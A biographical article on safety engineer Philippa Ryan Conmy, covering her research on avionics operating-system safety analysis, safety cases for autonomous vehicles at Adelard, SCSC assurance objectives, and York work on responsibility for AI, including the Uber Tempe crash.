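# Philippa Ryan Conmy: a career in safety assurance, from Adelard to York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy

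## Education and early research on software safety

Philippa Ryan Conmy is a British software safety engineer and the Lloyd's Register Foundation Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), a partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds work on engineering safety. She has published as Philippa Conmy, Philippa Ryan Conmy and Philippa Ryan. Other researchers share the last of these names, so the safest way to identify her work is by her ORCID (0000-0003-1307-5207), a permanent number unique to each researcher. White Rose's university repository list, *Items where authors include "Ryan Conmy, Philippa Mary"* (2025), links that number to her full name, and an index page headed *Philippa Conmy* shows the same number. Her page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Philippa Conmy*, is less reliable because it includes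 three papers by a different Philippa Ryan, on blockchain standards and on software that analyses students' writing.

### The vocabulary of safety assurance

A drone that inspects wind turbines at sea is a safety-critical system, meaning that its failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. Flying too close to a turbine is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, because a gust could then cause a collision. The drone's flight controller might have learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator, without a programmer writing out its rules. It would then be a machine-learning component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error.

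Before anyone flies the drone near a turbine, its developers need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, divides a safety case into objectives, argument, evidence and context. For the drone, one objective might be that it always keeps a minimum distance from the tower. The evidence might be flight tests and simulations, and the argument would explain why those results show that the drone meets the objective. The context might limit flights to moderate winds, because the same results would be much weaker evidence of safety in a gale.

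Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe. John McDermid, a York professor, writes in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* that safety belongs to the whole system, and that software on its own can be neither safe nor unsafe. A drone's control software, for example, can do no damage while it runs on a desktop computer. McDermid co-wrote several of Conmy's first papers, and much of her early research deals with the practical problems this principle causes.

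### From Leeds to York

Philippa Ryan Conmy's University of York staff page, *Dr Philippa Ryan*, lists a BSc in Maths and Music and an MSc in Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence, both from Leeds, followed by a PhD in Computer Science from York. It gives no dates for the Leeds degrees.

Her first graduate job was at Leeds General Infirmary, where she studied how to compress digital mammograms. Storage was a problem because a terabyte drive filled a whole room at the time, she recalled in the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024). But the compression had to preserve all the diagnostic detail, because losing it could harm a patient. She says this tension between saving space and protecting patients started her interest in safety, which she describes as "always a balancing act".

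She then moved to York for a doctorate in the safety of software for avionics, an aircraft's electronic systems, and worked there as a research associate for several years. Her first papers with York colleagues date from 2000 and concern the use of modern processors in safety-critical systems. Her thesis, *Safety analysis of computer resource management software*, followed in 2005. It concerned operating systems, which share a computer's processor time, memory and devices among the other programs running on it. Her master's degree had covered AI, but her published York research from these years did not apply it to safety. She said in the 2024 profile that putting AI into a safety-critical system had been counter to good industrial practice.

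### Many applications on one computer

Conmy's doctorate came as aircraft designers were changing how they arranged their computers. In the older, federated arrangement, each major function has its own hardware unit, which certifiers can consider more or less separately. Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues describe the drawbacks of this arrangement in *Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems*. Software in a federated system depends closely on its hardware, so a small functional change can force extensive rework of the safety case. A jet stays in service for 20 to 30 years, long enough for its processors to become obsolete. By the time of a major update, engineers may have lost so much knowledge of the design that they write a new safety case from scratch.

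Integrated modular avionics replaces the separate units with shared computers. Several applications run on one processor under one operating system. Partitions replace the physical separation between units, and the operating system gives each partition its own area of memory and slots of processor time. If one application gets stuck in an endless loop, its time slot should end and the next application should still run.

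The commercial attraction is incremental certification, in which an airline or manufacturer could change one application and re-examine only what the change affects. Nicholson and colleagues sorted possible changes into eight categories, from a change inside one partition to a change to the operating system. For the first kind, the arguments about the shared platform can remain unchanged. The later kinds generally need more analysis because they can affect applications that nobody meant to change. The approach also depends on spare capacity in the memory and time partitions, which lets an application grow without designers having to move its neighbours' boundaries.

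Much therefore depends on the operating system, which is hard to analyse for safety because it does not directly control functions such as flight or braking and so has no hazard of its own. The effect of a late response depends on which application was waiting, and a single fault can affect every application that shares the system. An analyst who studies the operating system alone therefore cannot tell which of its failures are dangerous, but one who waits for the complete aircraft may find a basic flaw only after the money has been spent. The problem also arose outside aviation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2002) described a growing trend towards building safety systems on general-purpose products such as Linux and Microsoft Windows.

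In *High Level Failure Analysis for Integrated Modular Avionics* (2001), Conmy and McDermid treated the computing platform as a system in its own right. They described what it provides to applications as six high-level functions, then used guide words, short prompts such as "late", to suggest ways each function could fail. The analysis exposed several weaknesses in the design. In *Safety Assurance Contracts for Integrated Modular Avionics* (2004), Conmy, Nicholson and McDermid added a way to record the results in contracts. Each contract states what one component relies on and what another guarantees, which shows engineers what they must preserve when they change either one.

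### Safe composition of real-time software

Conmy wrote the fullest worked account of the method with Iain Bate, a York specialist in real-time systems, whose software must finish its work by set deadlines. *Safe Composition of Real-Time Software* (Bate and Conmy, 2005) begins with the standards that certifiers then used, including Defence Standard 00-56 for British military equipment, DO-178B for civil avionics software and the more general IEC 61508. Their writers assumed a monolithic design, a single body of code that one team could examine as a whole. Safety analysis of that kind requires knowledge of the entire system and its hazards, which the supplier of one module doesn't have.

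Companies had still found a way to certify real-time operating systems. They applied some of the standards' procedures to the operating system, joined it to the application, and tested the two together. Green Hills Software had a product certified this way as part of a helicopter, and Honeywell did the same for an aircraft system. Bate and Conmy accept that this shows one configuration complies with the standards, but they object to the approach on several grounds. The developer must commit to an operating system early and may discover that it is unsuitable only after integration. The evidence applies only to the configuration tested, which makes later changes expensive. Following a procedure also doesn't establish that the specified behaviour is safe in the intended use. And some properties, such as timing, emerge only when the parts run together.

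They illustrate the last point with Mars Pathfinder, the NASA lander that began to reset itself a few days into its mission in 1997. A low-priority task held a resource that a high-priority task also needed. Medium-priority tasks then interrupted the low-priority task before it could release the resource, which kept the high-priority task waiting. Another high-priority task detected the delay and reset the system. A default setting in the operating system allowed this to happen, so the operating system was working as its designers intended but its behaviour was wrong for that spacecraft.

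Bate and Conmy propose to analyse the operating system first, without any particular application, and to connect the results to real hazards later. They acknowledge that a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration had found it extremely difficult to show that context-free test results are relevant to any given application. To address this, they explicitly mark where context is missing so that the application developer can supply it.

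The analysis has five steps:

1. The analyst studies the operating system's specification, especially communication, scheduling and memory management.
2. The analyst lists every call that an application can make to it, along with its other key services.
3. A matrix matches those services to six high-level functions, such as secure and timely communication, controlled access to the processor, and health monitoring.
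4. For each function, the analyst applies the guide words omission, commission (doing something unwanted), early, late and value. For each failure that these suggest, the analyst lists possible causes and writes a "derived requirement" to prevent each cause.
5. The analyst merges the duplicates.

The guide words come from SHARD, a technique in another York thesis, Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999). The matrix in step 3 fixed a problem with the first attempts, which had examined each call in isolation and revealed little about a failure's effects or possible causes.

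For their example Bate and Conmy chose a version of L4, a microkernel, which is an operating system that provides only the most basic services. It has just seven calls, and they had its source code. Part of their analysis of access to the processor looks like this (a thread is one running strand of a program):

| Failure | Possible cause | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Thread does not run when it should | The application set the wrong priority | Set the correct priority, and prevent application threads from changing priorities |
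| Thread starts late | The previous thread overran | Enforce interrupts for certain threads |
| Thread finishes late | An interrupt stopped it partway | Disable interrupts for certain threads |
| Thread finishes late | Memory access took longer than expected | Use "real-time address spaces", areas of memory with predictable access times |

Two of these requirements conflict, since one enforces interrupts and the other disables them, and the conflict cannot be resolved from the operating system alone. Some requirements fall to the application's developers, some to the operating system's developers, and some to the hardware's. A component of this size usually has between 20 and 30 requirements after merging, which is a manageable number.

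The example application is a control loop of the kind that moves an aircraft's flaps. It compares the flap's actual position with the one the pilot requested and computes a correction from the error, the error's accumulated total and its rate of change. Software usually splits the job into three tasks that must run in order: sampling the sensors, calculating the correction and driving the actuator. In the worst case, the time from the release of the first task to the completion of the last must stay below the loop's deadline. Bate and Conmy derive eight requirements from loops like this and trace each one to the earlier analysis. They trace the need to finish by a deadline, for instance, to the slow memory access in the table's last row.

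In ordinary software design, a contract specifies the results a called function will deliver if the calling program meets certain preconditions. That works when the function only does what the caller requests. But an operating system schedules threads by its own rules, so Bate and Conmy widen the contract to cover architecture, behaviour and performance, and mark each condition as either fixed or open to choice.

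For example, one L4 contract guarantees predictable memory access times on the fixed condition that no task's address space exceeds 256 kilobytes. The flap loop's calculation task would probably fit. If its health checks made it too big, the developer could split it into separate calculation and health-monitoring tasks. This would reduce performance, because more data would pass between tasks, but it would help safety by separating the two functions better. The developer could also catch violations while the system runs, or redesign the operating system.

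The application developer considers hazards last, returning to the failure tables to add a column for the effect of each failure. A flight-control thread that finishes late could cause the loss of an aerodynamically unstable aircraft. In an engine controller, the same delay may only make the fuel flow slightly wrong for a moment. The operating system and the fault are the same in both cases, but only the flight-control system needs the stricter contract.

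It is less clear how well the method would work on a larger system. Even the small L4 example generated large tables, and no analyst can prove that the guide words have uncovered every failure. Bate and Conmy concede that replacing a component with any other that meets its contracts, though possible in theory, is difficult in practice because there are many dependencies between conditions. They claim the more modest benefit that engineers can see what a change affects. The method also needs access to source code, which a commercial supplier may not want to give. They wrote that industry was already using the method but left the results for later work, so the paper demonstrates it only on a favourable case.

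Certification practice moved in a compatible direction. A new issue of Defence Standard 00-56 let applicants use new methods of analysis if their evidence was adequate. In civil aviation, DO-297 provides for separate application suppliers, platform suppliers and integrators, and for parallel, independent certification, as Pautet (2020) explains in university lecture slides. The difficulty remained, and Fleming and Leveson's later paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, proposed another procedure for the hazard analysis.

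After her doctorate, Conmy pursued the same question in hardware. She and Bate studied field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, in a York project funded by the Ministry of Defence, with BAE Systems as a partner. In *Certification of FPGAs*, Conmy and Bate (2009) outlined a safety argument for reconfiguring a chip to clear single event upsets, which are stray changes to stored bits that radiation can cause. In *Component-Based Safety Analysis of FPGAs*, Conmy and Bate (2010) analysed the faults of individual electronic components, combined the results across modules and used them in the safety case for the whole system. She then left the university to work in industry as a safety consultant, assessing other people's systems.

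## Safety consultancy at Adelard

Adelard is the only employer that public sources name for Conmy's years in industry. It is a London consultancy that specialises in the safety of computer-based systems, and it has belonged to NCC Group, a cyber-security company, since 2022. According to the *Safety and assurance cases* page on its website, Adelard's staff write safety cases for new and old equipment, analyse hazards and help clients answer challenges from regulators. Adelard describes its manual on safety cases for computer-based systems, which the nuclear industry paid for, as the first ever published.

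Conmy worked as both a safety consultant and an independent assessor. A consultant usually helps the developer identify hazards, plan the evidence and write the argument. An independent assessor reads a safety case that someone else has written and looks for places where the evidence does not support the claims. According to her University of York staff page, Conmy wrote safety cases and gave expert advice in the nuclear, defence, medical and AI fields. In her 2024 interview with the university, she described working as an auditor and assessor on aerospace systems, medical devices, maritime systems and autonomous cars. She said that even a low-risk system can need a huge amount of documentation, so an assessor has to be pragmatic and draw out the issues that really matter to safety.

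Publications list her at Adelard from 2019, but no public source gives the date she joined, her job title there or any earlier industrial employer. Her employer for most of the 2010s is therefore not publicly documented. The programme of ESREL 2022, a European reliability conference, still listed her at Adelard that September, though it may have kept the affiliation she gave when she submitted her work. Apart from research that Adelard published, no public source connects her with a particular client's project.

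### Claims, arguments and evidence

Adelard builds its safety cases in a notation called claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). Conmy helped explain it in "Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance", a 2019 article for the IEEE magazine *Computer*, which ComputingEdge (2021) reprinted. She wrote the article with Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and Adelard's Heidy Khlaaf and Gareth Fletcher.

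As in any safety case, a claim is a statement about a property of the system, and the argument links it to the evidence. The top claim is usually something like "the system is adequately safe", which is too vague for any test to confirm or refute. The analyst therefore works downwards using five kinds of step, called blocks. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, decomposition splits it into parts, and substitution replaces it with a claim about something equivalent. Calculation or proof derives a value, and evidence incorporation attaches the results at the bottom. A step may also need a side claim explaining why the step is valid.

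One branch of the article's example, for a vehicle's vision system, runs like this:

1. The top claim is that the vision system is safe.
2. The analyst decomposes it into attributes, including accuracy, robustness, reliability and security. A side claim would have to justify this list as complete.
3. The analyst decomposes "reliability is adequate" by possible sources of unreliability.
4. One of the resulting claims is that the code has no run-time errors.
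5. The evidence for that claim would come from static analysis, which examines code without running it.

The Adelard team ran such an analysis on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used open-source program that recognises objects in images. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and many places where the code did not check that data was valid. A missing check could let the program load wrong but plausible weights, the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. A well-trained network could therefore fail because of ordinary mistakes in the C code around it. Some of the faults were in the training code and would matter only if the vehicle kept learning in use.

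The robustness branch had a bigger gap. Researchers at the time were concentrating on pointwise robustness, which a classifier *f* has at an input *x* if *f(y)* = *f(x)* for every input *y* in a small region around *x*. For a photograph, the region might contain every copy with slightly altered pixels. Conmy and her co-authors doubted that such proofs gave much confidence in a vehicle. The choice of region was arbitrary, and nobody can list in advance every input a car will meet. The usual mathematical measures of closeness also matched human vision poorly, and an attacker could simply cover up a stop sign. Other methods could verify more general behaviour, but only against a precise specification, which is notoriously hard to write for a perception system.

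The article also criticised companies because they tend to get an autonomous vehicle's functions working first and add safety and security as it moves from the laboratory to test roads and then to public use. How much a component must be trusted depends on its eventual use, and a vehicle that becomes a key part of a city's transport must meet stricter requirements than a prototype. A company that discovers those requirements late may have a design that it cannot scale up or, at worst, cannot deploy at all.

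### Testing an autonomous golf cart

The article came out of TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on autonomous road vehicles. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) presented the project's results as eight technical notes. The partners were Adelard and City in Britain, and Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the company Witz in Japan. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), York's research programme funded with Lloyd's Register Foundation, partly funded the project. The AAIP later became the CfAA.

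Conmy, credited as Philippa Ryan, co-wrote the opening note on assurance cases, which are the same kind of argument as safety cases but can cover any important property, such as security. She was also first author on Topic Note 5, about simulation and dynamic testing, which she wrote with Fletcher and Kazuki Imai of Witz.

The note starts from an estimate by the RAND Corporation that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Existing fleets would need decades or centuries to cover that distance. Sending an untested car onto public roads is also hard to defend ethically. Simulation is the practical alternative, and the note distinguishes four levels of realism:

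| Test environment | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | Potentially cheap and quick; possible early in development; can stage accidents safely | Sensor data may be unrealistic; needs powerful computers |
| Real hardware with virtual or artificial surroundings ("hardware in the loop") | Tests the actual equipment; can stage accidents at little or no risk | Some inputs are still unrealistic; the surroundings restrict the vehicle's behaviour |
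| Test track | Real inputs, including events nobody anticipated | Hard to repeat a test or locate a fault |
| Public road | Real inputs in the public environment | No control over conditions; more risk to other people |

The team tried the first two on a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. The cart carried a stereo camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. YOLO identified people and vehicles, and the control system chose a speed based on what was ahead and how far away it was. The team ran the tests early in the cart's development to learn whether existing test methods worked for a system with a machine-learning component.

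Timing was the main problem in ViViD, the virtual environment. The simulated lidar ran too slowly at full detail, so the team kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Even on a very powerful computer, the software needed about a minute to process 57 seconds of data, and the delay accumulated. Processing cycles also varied in length between runs, so the tests were not repeatable. This undermines regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. If the simulator behaves differently each time, they cannot assume that the change caused a different result.

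For the second set of tests, the cart drove on rollers in a small room, facing a panel with the back of a car printed on it. It reached its planned top speed and held it when nothing was in the way. But it detected the printed car so rarely that the tests involving another vehicle were almost impossible. YOLO often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture, and a piece of nearby equipment as a fridge. Conmy and her co-authors suggested either printing a road behind the car or discarding the label "bed" and using the network's second or third most confident label, since "car" was often among the lower-ranked labels. Discarding "bed" would correct only that error and would not change the network's weights.

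The team also found a braking problem in the room. The measured distance to a stationary object varied from frame to frame, so the system sometimes treated a safe distance as too short and sent a brake command. After a single command, the cart would not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, an undocumented feature unrelated to machine learning. The team proposed that the cart should react only after several consecutive brake signals, which would prevent false stops but slightly delay real ones.

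Another fault affected the lidar, a safety mechanism meant to cover the camera's blind spot and override the controls if something came too close. It sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. When the team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the cart stopped later than it should have according to the lidar's log. The team left the cause for further analysis.

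The missed car, the full stop and the blind spot had not appeared in ViViD, which tested the control algorithm against idealised equipment. But to fit the cart into the test room, the team had scaled down speeds and distances, and the vision sensors then gave much less consistent readings than at the distances their specification assumed. Many of the findings therefore cast doubt on the test equipment and are weak evidence about the machine learning. The team concluded in the note that even a result that matches expectations may not be trustworthy. They recommended that developers state what each simulation is for, justify how far they trust it, and explain any change they made to the vehicle to suit the test. The evidence comes from one early prototype, and the team reported its detection rate only as "low". Conmy returned to simulation in her later work on inspection drones.

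### Safety case templates for Dstl

Adelard next wrote a set of reusable arguments for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), including Conmy, Khlaaf and Luke Hinde, produced templates on safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors that use machine learning, and changes to a system over time. They had two uses in mind, a vehicle carrying equipment over fairly easy ground and a surveillance drone, and did not cover the ethics or legality of autonomous weapons.

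The templates add "defeaters" to the CAE notation. A defeater is a reason why evidence might not support a claim. Suppose a developer claims that a drone can recognise people at night. A record of people it failed to recognise would be a rebutting defeater, because it suggests that the claim is false. Finding that all the test images came from one street would be an undercutting defeater, because the tests would give less reason to believe the claim, though it might still be true. Adelard held workshops in June and July 2020 where outside experts helped look for defeaters.

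The hazard analysis template has six claims. The first three concern what goes into the analysis:

- **CH1.1: the criteria for judging risk are adequate.** Engineers usually combine the likelihood of an accident with its severity in a table. Likelihood is difficult for machine learning, because developers measure performance on a set of examples while the table may need failures per hour of operation, and only some mistakes are dangerous. Military tables also treat people who work with a system differently from bystanders, a boundary that becomes unclear when nobody operates it.
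- **CH1.2: the process is appropriate.** Checklists and guide words, which Conmy had used at York, still apply, but they may need adapting. Without an operator, fewer people may be exposed to physical hazards, but there is also less chance of someone stepping in when a function fails. Simulation may uncover new hazards, provided that the developers can show that the simulator is fit for the purpose.
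- **CH1.3: suitable people carry it out.** The team should include end users, safety engineers and experts in the specific kind of machine learning.

The other three concern the results:

- **CH1.4: the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios.** Some hazards, such as fire, are common to many systems. Others depend on the mission, for example when a drone misidentifies a waypoint. The two can overlap, since cold makes surfaces hazardous and may also impair the computer.
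- **CH1.5: it identifies all credible causes.** With machine learning these include biased training, unfamiliar inputs, software bugs and slow responses. They also include errors within the expected tolerance. A component that is right 90% of the time will be wrong in one case in ten even when nothing has broken.
- **CH1.6: it identifies all potential controls.** The best control removes a cause altogether, and others detect a problem or limit its effects. A separate step in the requirements template decides which of them are practicable. British practice expects developers to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, taking account of the cost and effort of each control.

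The team listed defeaters for these claims and possible responses. For instance, if nobody can estimate how often a component will fail, developers can assume the worst case or begin with a limited deployment. If a control might introduce new failures, they should review it for those too. Many responses rely on expert review, but one listed defeater is that suitable experts are hard to find. Bloomfield and colleagues also accept that it is hard to show that a hazard analysis is complete. When they finished the report, they had support from reviewers but had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle.

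Another template covers safety monitors, which are simpler systems that watch a machine-learning component and intervene when they detect signs of a problem. It presents monitors as necessary because of the performance of vision systems at the time, and gives 80% as a plausible figure for the share of pedestrians a system could track if they were visible for at least a second. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the component performs badly, such as poor weather. A health guard looks for signs of trouble inside the component, and a behaviour guard checks its inputs and outputs against set limits. If the sensors fail, the vehicle might slow down and stop. But a monitor can miss an unstable component if every wrong output stays within the permitted limits.

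A TIGARS experiment by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Peter Popov of City had shown a related difficulty with backup systems. They retrained a neural network that detected attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had classified correctly before. Bloomfield and colleagues warned that retraining a vehicle's vision system might similarly leave it unable to compensate for particular lidar failures, though they had not tested this.

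### The working group on autonomous systems

Conmy also worked on guidance for the wider industry through the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. According to Alexander (2018), in *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*, the group was set up because existing standards did not adequately address the hazards of autonomous systems, and many of the underlying problems seemed to be the same across industries. Its main publication is a list of objectives that developers should meet. Conmy is one of 21 authors named in the first version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019), and she contributed to the next two. The contributor lists give only names and employers, so her share of the work is unclear.

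The first version covered only computation, meaning the learned algorithm and the software and hardware that run it. The second, in 2020, added the architecture around the algorithm, such as checks on its sensors, and the complete platform, such as a car. The third version (SCSC, 2022) follows each objective with a discussion and examples of how to meet it. The group chose not to define "autonomous", to avoid a long and uninformative debate.

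Objective COM1-1 is that "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately." Developers should know where their training data came from and protect it from unauthorised changes. An attacker who adds a few malicious examples to a dataset could create a hidden weakness to exploit later. Labels can also be uncertain even without tampering, because one person may label someone walking beside a bicycle as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist.

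The aim of COM1-3 is that "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." Training data acts as an implicit specification that nobody can read through and approve, so developers need to argue that their data suits the task. The right choice of data isn't always obvious. For example, a system for recognising British traffic signs might become more robust if its training includes foreign signs.

The guidance uses words such as "appropriately" and leaves developers to explain and justify how they apply. The group accepted this so that the guidance would work across industries. It wrote in 2022 that the objectives had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice and were not yet "proven through use". By then, experience on several projects had led it to reword one platform objective and drop another as unnecessary. A fourth version, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems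 V4*, followed in February 2024.

In February 2022, the club's newsletter, SCSC's *Safety Systems* (2022), already listed Conmy as the group's lead, with an Adelard email address. She later moved to the University of York to do research on assuring AI, and her staff page from her time as a research fellow there describes her as the group's current chair. The club's web page, SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, still named her as its contact in 2026.

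## Return to York and research on responsibility for AI

Conmy moved back to the University of York between mid-2022 and mid-2023. In June 2022 she still gave an Adelard address in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), written with Yi Qi and others at the University of Liverpool. By July 2023 she had a paper with three York colleagues at a conference in Edinburgh. These dates are approximate, because no public source gives her start date and papers often appear months after they are written.

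The Liverpool paper led towards the question of responsibility that she took up at York. It adapts HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which experts apply guide words to each part of a design, to an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock. Qi and colleagues analysed the whole vehicle, then the development of its machine-learning component, then the inside of the learned model. A camera that sends no data can leave the vehicle drifting in the current. During development, a person who mislabels training images creates a "latent hazard", which hurts nobody directly but may later make the vehicle misread its surroundings. The analysis can therefore trace an accident to work someone did long before it, but it doesn't settle whether that person should be held responsible.

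In her 2024 interview with the University of York, Conmy said that AI and autonomous systems had suddenly become big news while she was an assessor in industry. Most AI, especially machine learning, is very hard to design safely and to assure, and she wanted to help solve that problem. She said the work of the AAIP, the York programme that had partly funded TIGARS, matched her views on good safety practice, and that industry could apply its research.

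In 2016, a review for Lloyd's Register Foundation identified assurance and regulation, particularly of safety, as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems. The University of York later announced a £12 million investment in the programme. McDermid, Conmy's co-author from her doctoral years, directed it from its official launch in July 2018 (University of York, *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme*, 2018). Conmy arrived in 2022, the programme's penultimate year. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, launched in April 2024 as a partnership that Lloyd's Register Foundation values at £10 million.

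### The responsibility project

Her first documented post after the move was as a research fellow on both the AAIP and the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, had awarded York £700,000 for AR-TAS in November 2021. According to the University of York's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities*, philosophers and lawyers would clarify what responsibility means, and engineers would adapt safety assurance methods so that people could trace it. The team would then try the result on real cases. Conmy is not among the six investigators named in the announcement, but the University of York's *Project team* page lists her as a researcher co-investigator, so she probably joined after the award.

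Ibrahim Habli, a York computer scientist who had worked with the NHS on assuring digital systems, led the project. Zoe Porter, whose doctorate is in philosophy, works on moral responsibility and was first author of the paper that defines the project's terms. Joanna Al-Qaddoumi, of York Law School, helped devise and draft that paper and co-wrote the papers on modelling. McDermid, who had given expert evidence in several legal cases about complex systems, also helped devise the definitions. Phillip Morgan, a specialist in the law of civil wrongs, and Paul Noordhof, a philosopher of causation, were also investigators.

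Conmy's part was to turn the definitions into something a safety engineer could use. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues broke responsibility down into statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and her modelling work starts from that formula. The 2025 journal version in turn takes its graphical notation from her.

### Four senses of responsibility

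Suppose a test car's software is meant to warn a safety driver about pedestrians. It warns the driver late, the driver brakes late, and the car hits someone. "Who was responsible?" could then mean at least four things.

Role responsibility means the duties a person or organisation has because of the position it holds. The driver has a duty to watch the road, and the company to analyse the risks before the test. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the actor's other duties. For example, an engineer shouldn't have to meet a delivery date that conflicts with making the product safe.

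Causal responsibility requires only that someone or something was a cause of the outcome, even if not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Both the late warning and the late braking could meet this test.

Legal responsibility, or liability, has stricter conditions. Someone claiming negligence must show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Criminal liability usually requires a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness.

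Moral responsibility in this scheme takes two forms, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is also accountable, and can fairly be blamed, if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other.

The car's software can have a task and can be a cause, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable or morally responsible. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and they argue that it isn't a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. Anyone investigating liability or blame therefore has to look beyond the software to the people and institutions around it.

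That inquiry often goes wrong. A "responsibility gap" arises when it would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for behaviour they could not fully predict. So many people supply data, tools, components and approvals that it may be impossible to trace any one person's part, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The nearest operator may become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system that other people built.

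Some philosophers see an advantage in the gap. Munch and colleagues argue that it can spare individuals unfair blame and the burden of deciding. Conmy and her co-authors disagree because they think unclear duties expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from accidents. Both sides want to avoid scapegoats, so the York team's case depends on showing that clearer duties would protect operators. The team also needs a method for making those duties clear.

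### Modelling who does what

In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues set out such a method. They adapted an existing notation for the duties of people who operate critical systems, and extended it to those who develop, supply and regulate these systems.

A diagram in the notation has three kinds of element. An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, marked with an asterisk if it belongs to an AI system. A resource is something an actor produces or uses, such as a dataset or a warning. Labelled arrows show which sense of responsibility connects an actor to an occurrence, who uses a resource, and who is subordinate to whom. Another arrow shows one element standing in for another.

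A team that includes safety engineers, lawyers and specialists in the application builds and analyses the model as follows:

1. List the main actors in both development and operation.
2. List the occurrences and resources in operation, including legal duties and duties to follow safety standards.
3. Work back from these to the development tasks and resources behind them.
4. Decide what kind of responsibility or other relationship connects each pair of elements, and draw the diagram.
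5. Apply guide words to each occurrence and resource, and work out how each failure would affect safety.
6. Add a task, or give it to a different actor, where the analysis exposes a problem, and then repeat the review.

Conmy had used guide words such as "late" and "omission" on operating systems more than 20 years earlier. The new set also covers failures in how people divide work. "Misassigned" means the wrong actor has a task, perhaps someone not trained for it. "Overloaded" means an actor has too much to do, and "duplicated" means two actors do the same job and may conflict.

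In the test car example, the analyst would attach "late" to the warning and ask what happens next. The driver has less time, so the intervention may be late too. After a collision, the arrow from the software changes from a task to a cause. The driver's arrow may change to moral accountability or even liability, although the software helped cause the driver's failure. The analyst can then extend the diagram back to whoever designed the software or supplied its training data.

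The completed diagrams can go into a safety case as evidence that the developer looked for missing or unsuitable duties. They might also help engineers show after an accident that they worked with due diligence. That would be useful because engineers have not yet agreed on good practice for machine learning, so a developer can't simply point to an accepted standard.

### The Tempe crash

The team's main worked case is a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car, a modified Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

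The software detected Herzberg but kept changing its classification of her. Each change erased the record of her path, so the system couldn't predict where she was going. It determined that it needed to avoid her only 1.3 seconds before impact, according to the University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*. The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late.

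Uber had removed other protections. BTW Media, summarising the board's findings, reports that the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off whenever the car drove itself. About five months before the crash, Uber had given one operator in each car the work previously done by two. It rarely reviewed the in-car video that could have revealed distracted drivers.

Conmy's first paper on the crash was *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (2023), with McDermid, Habli and Porter. They listed the safety measures in place at the time, how well each worked and who was supposed to carry it out. Porter and colleagues later cited the paper, along with the official report, for the conclusion that Uber had not built enough protection into the car, established a good safety culture or employed engineers with suitable safety knowledge.

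*What's my role?* added the diagrams and the result of the criminal case. Ryan and colleagues judged that every finding in this table contributed causally to the crash:

| Finding | Actor | Duty they identified | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver not attentive | Safety driver | Legal duty; compliance with training | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the driver | Uber ATG | None | Not tested |
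| Inadequate risk analysis | Uber ATG | Good practice, but no known legal duty | Not tested |
| Automated braking switched off | Uber ATG | Good practice, but no known legal duty | Not tested |
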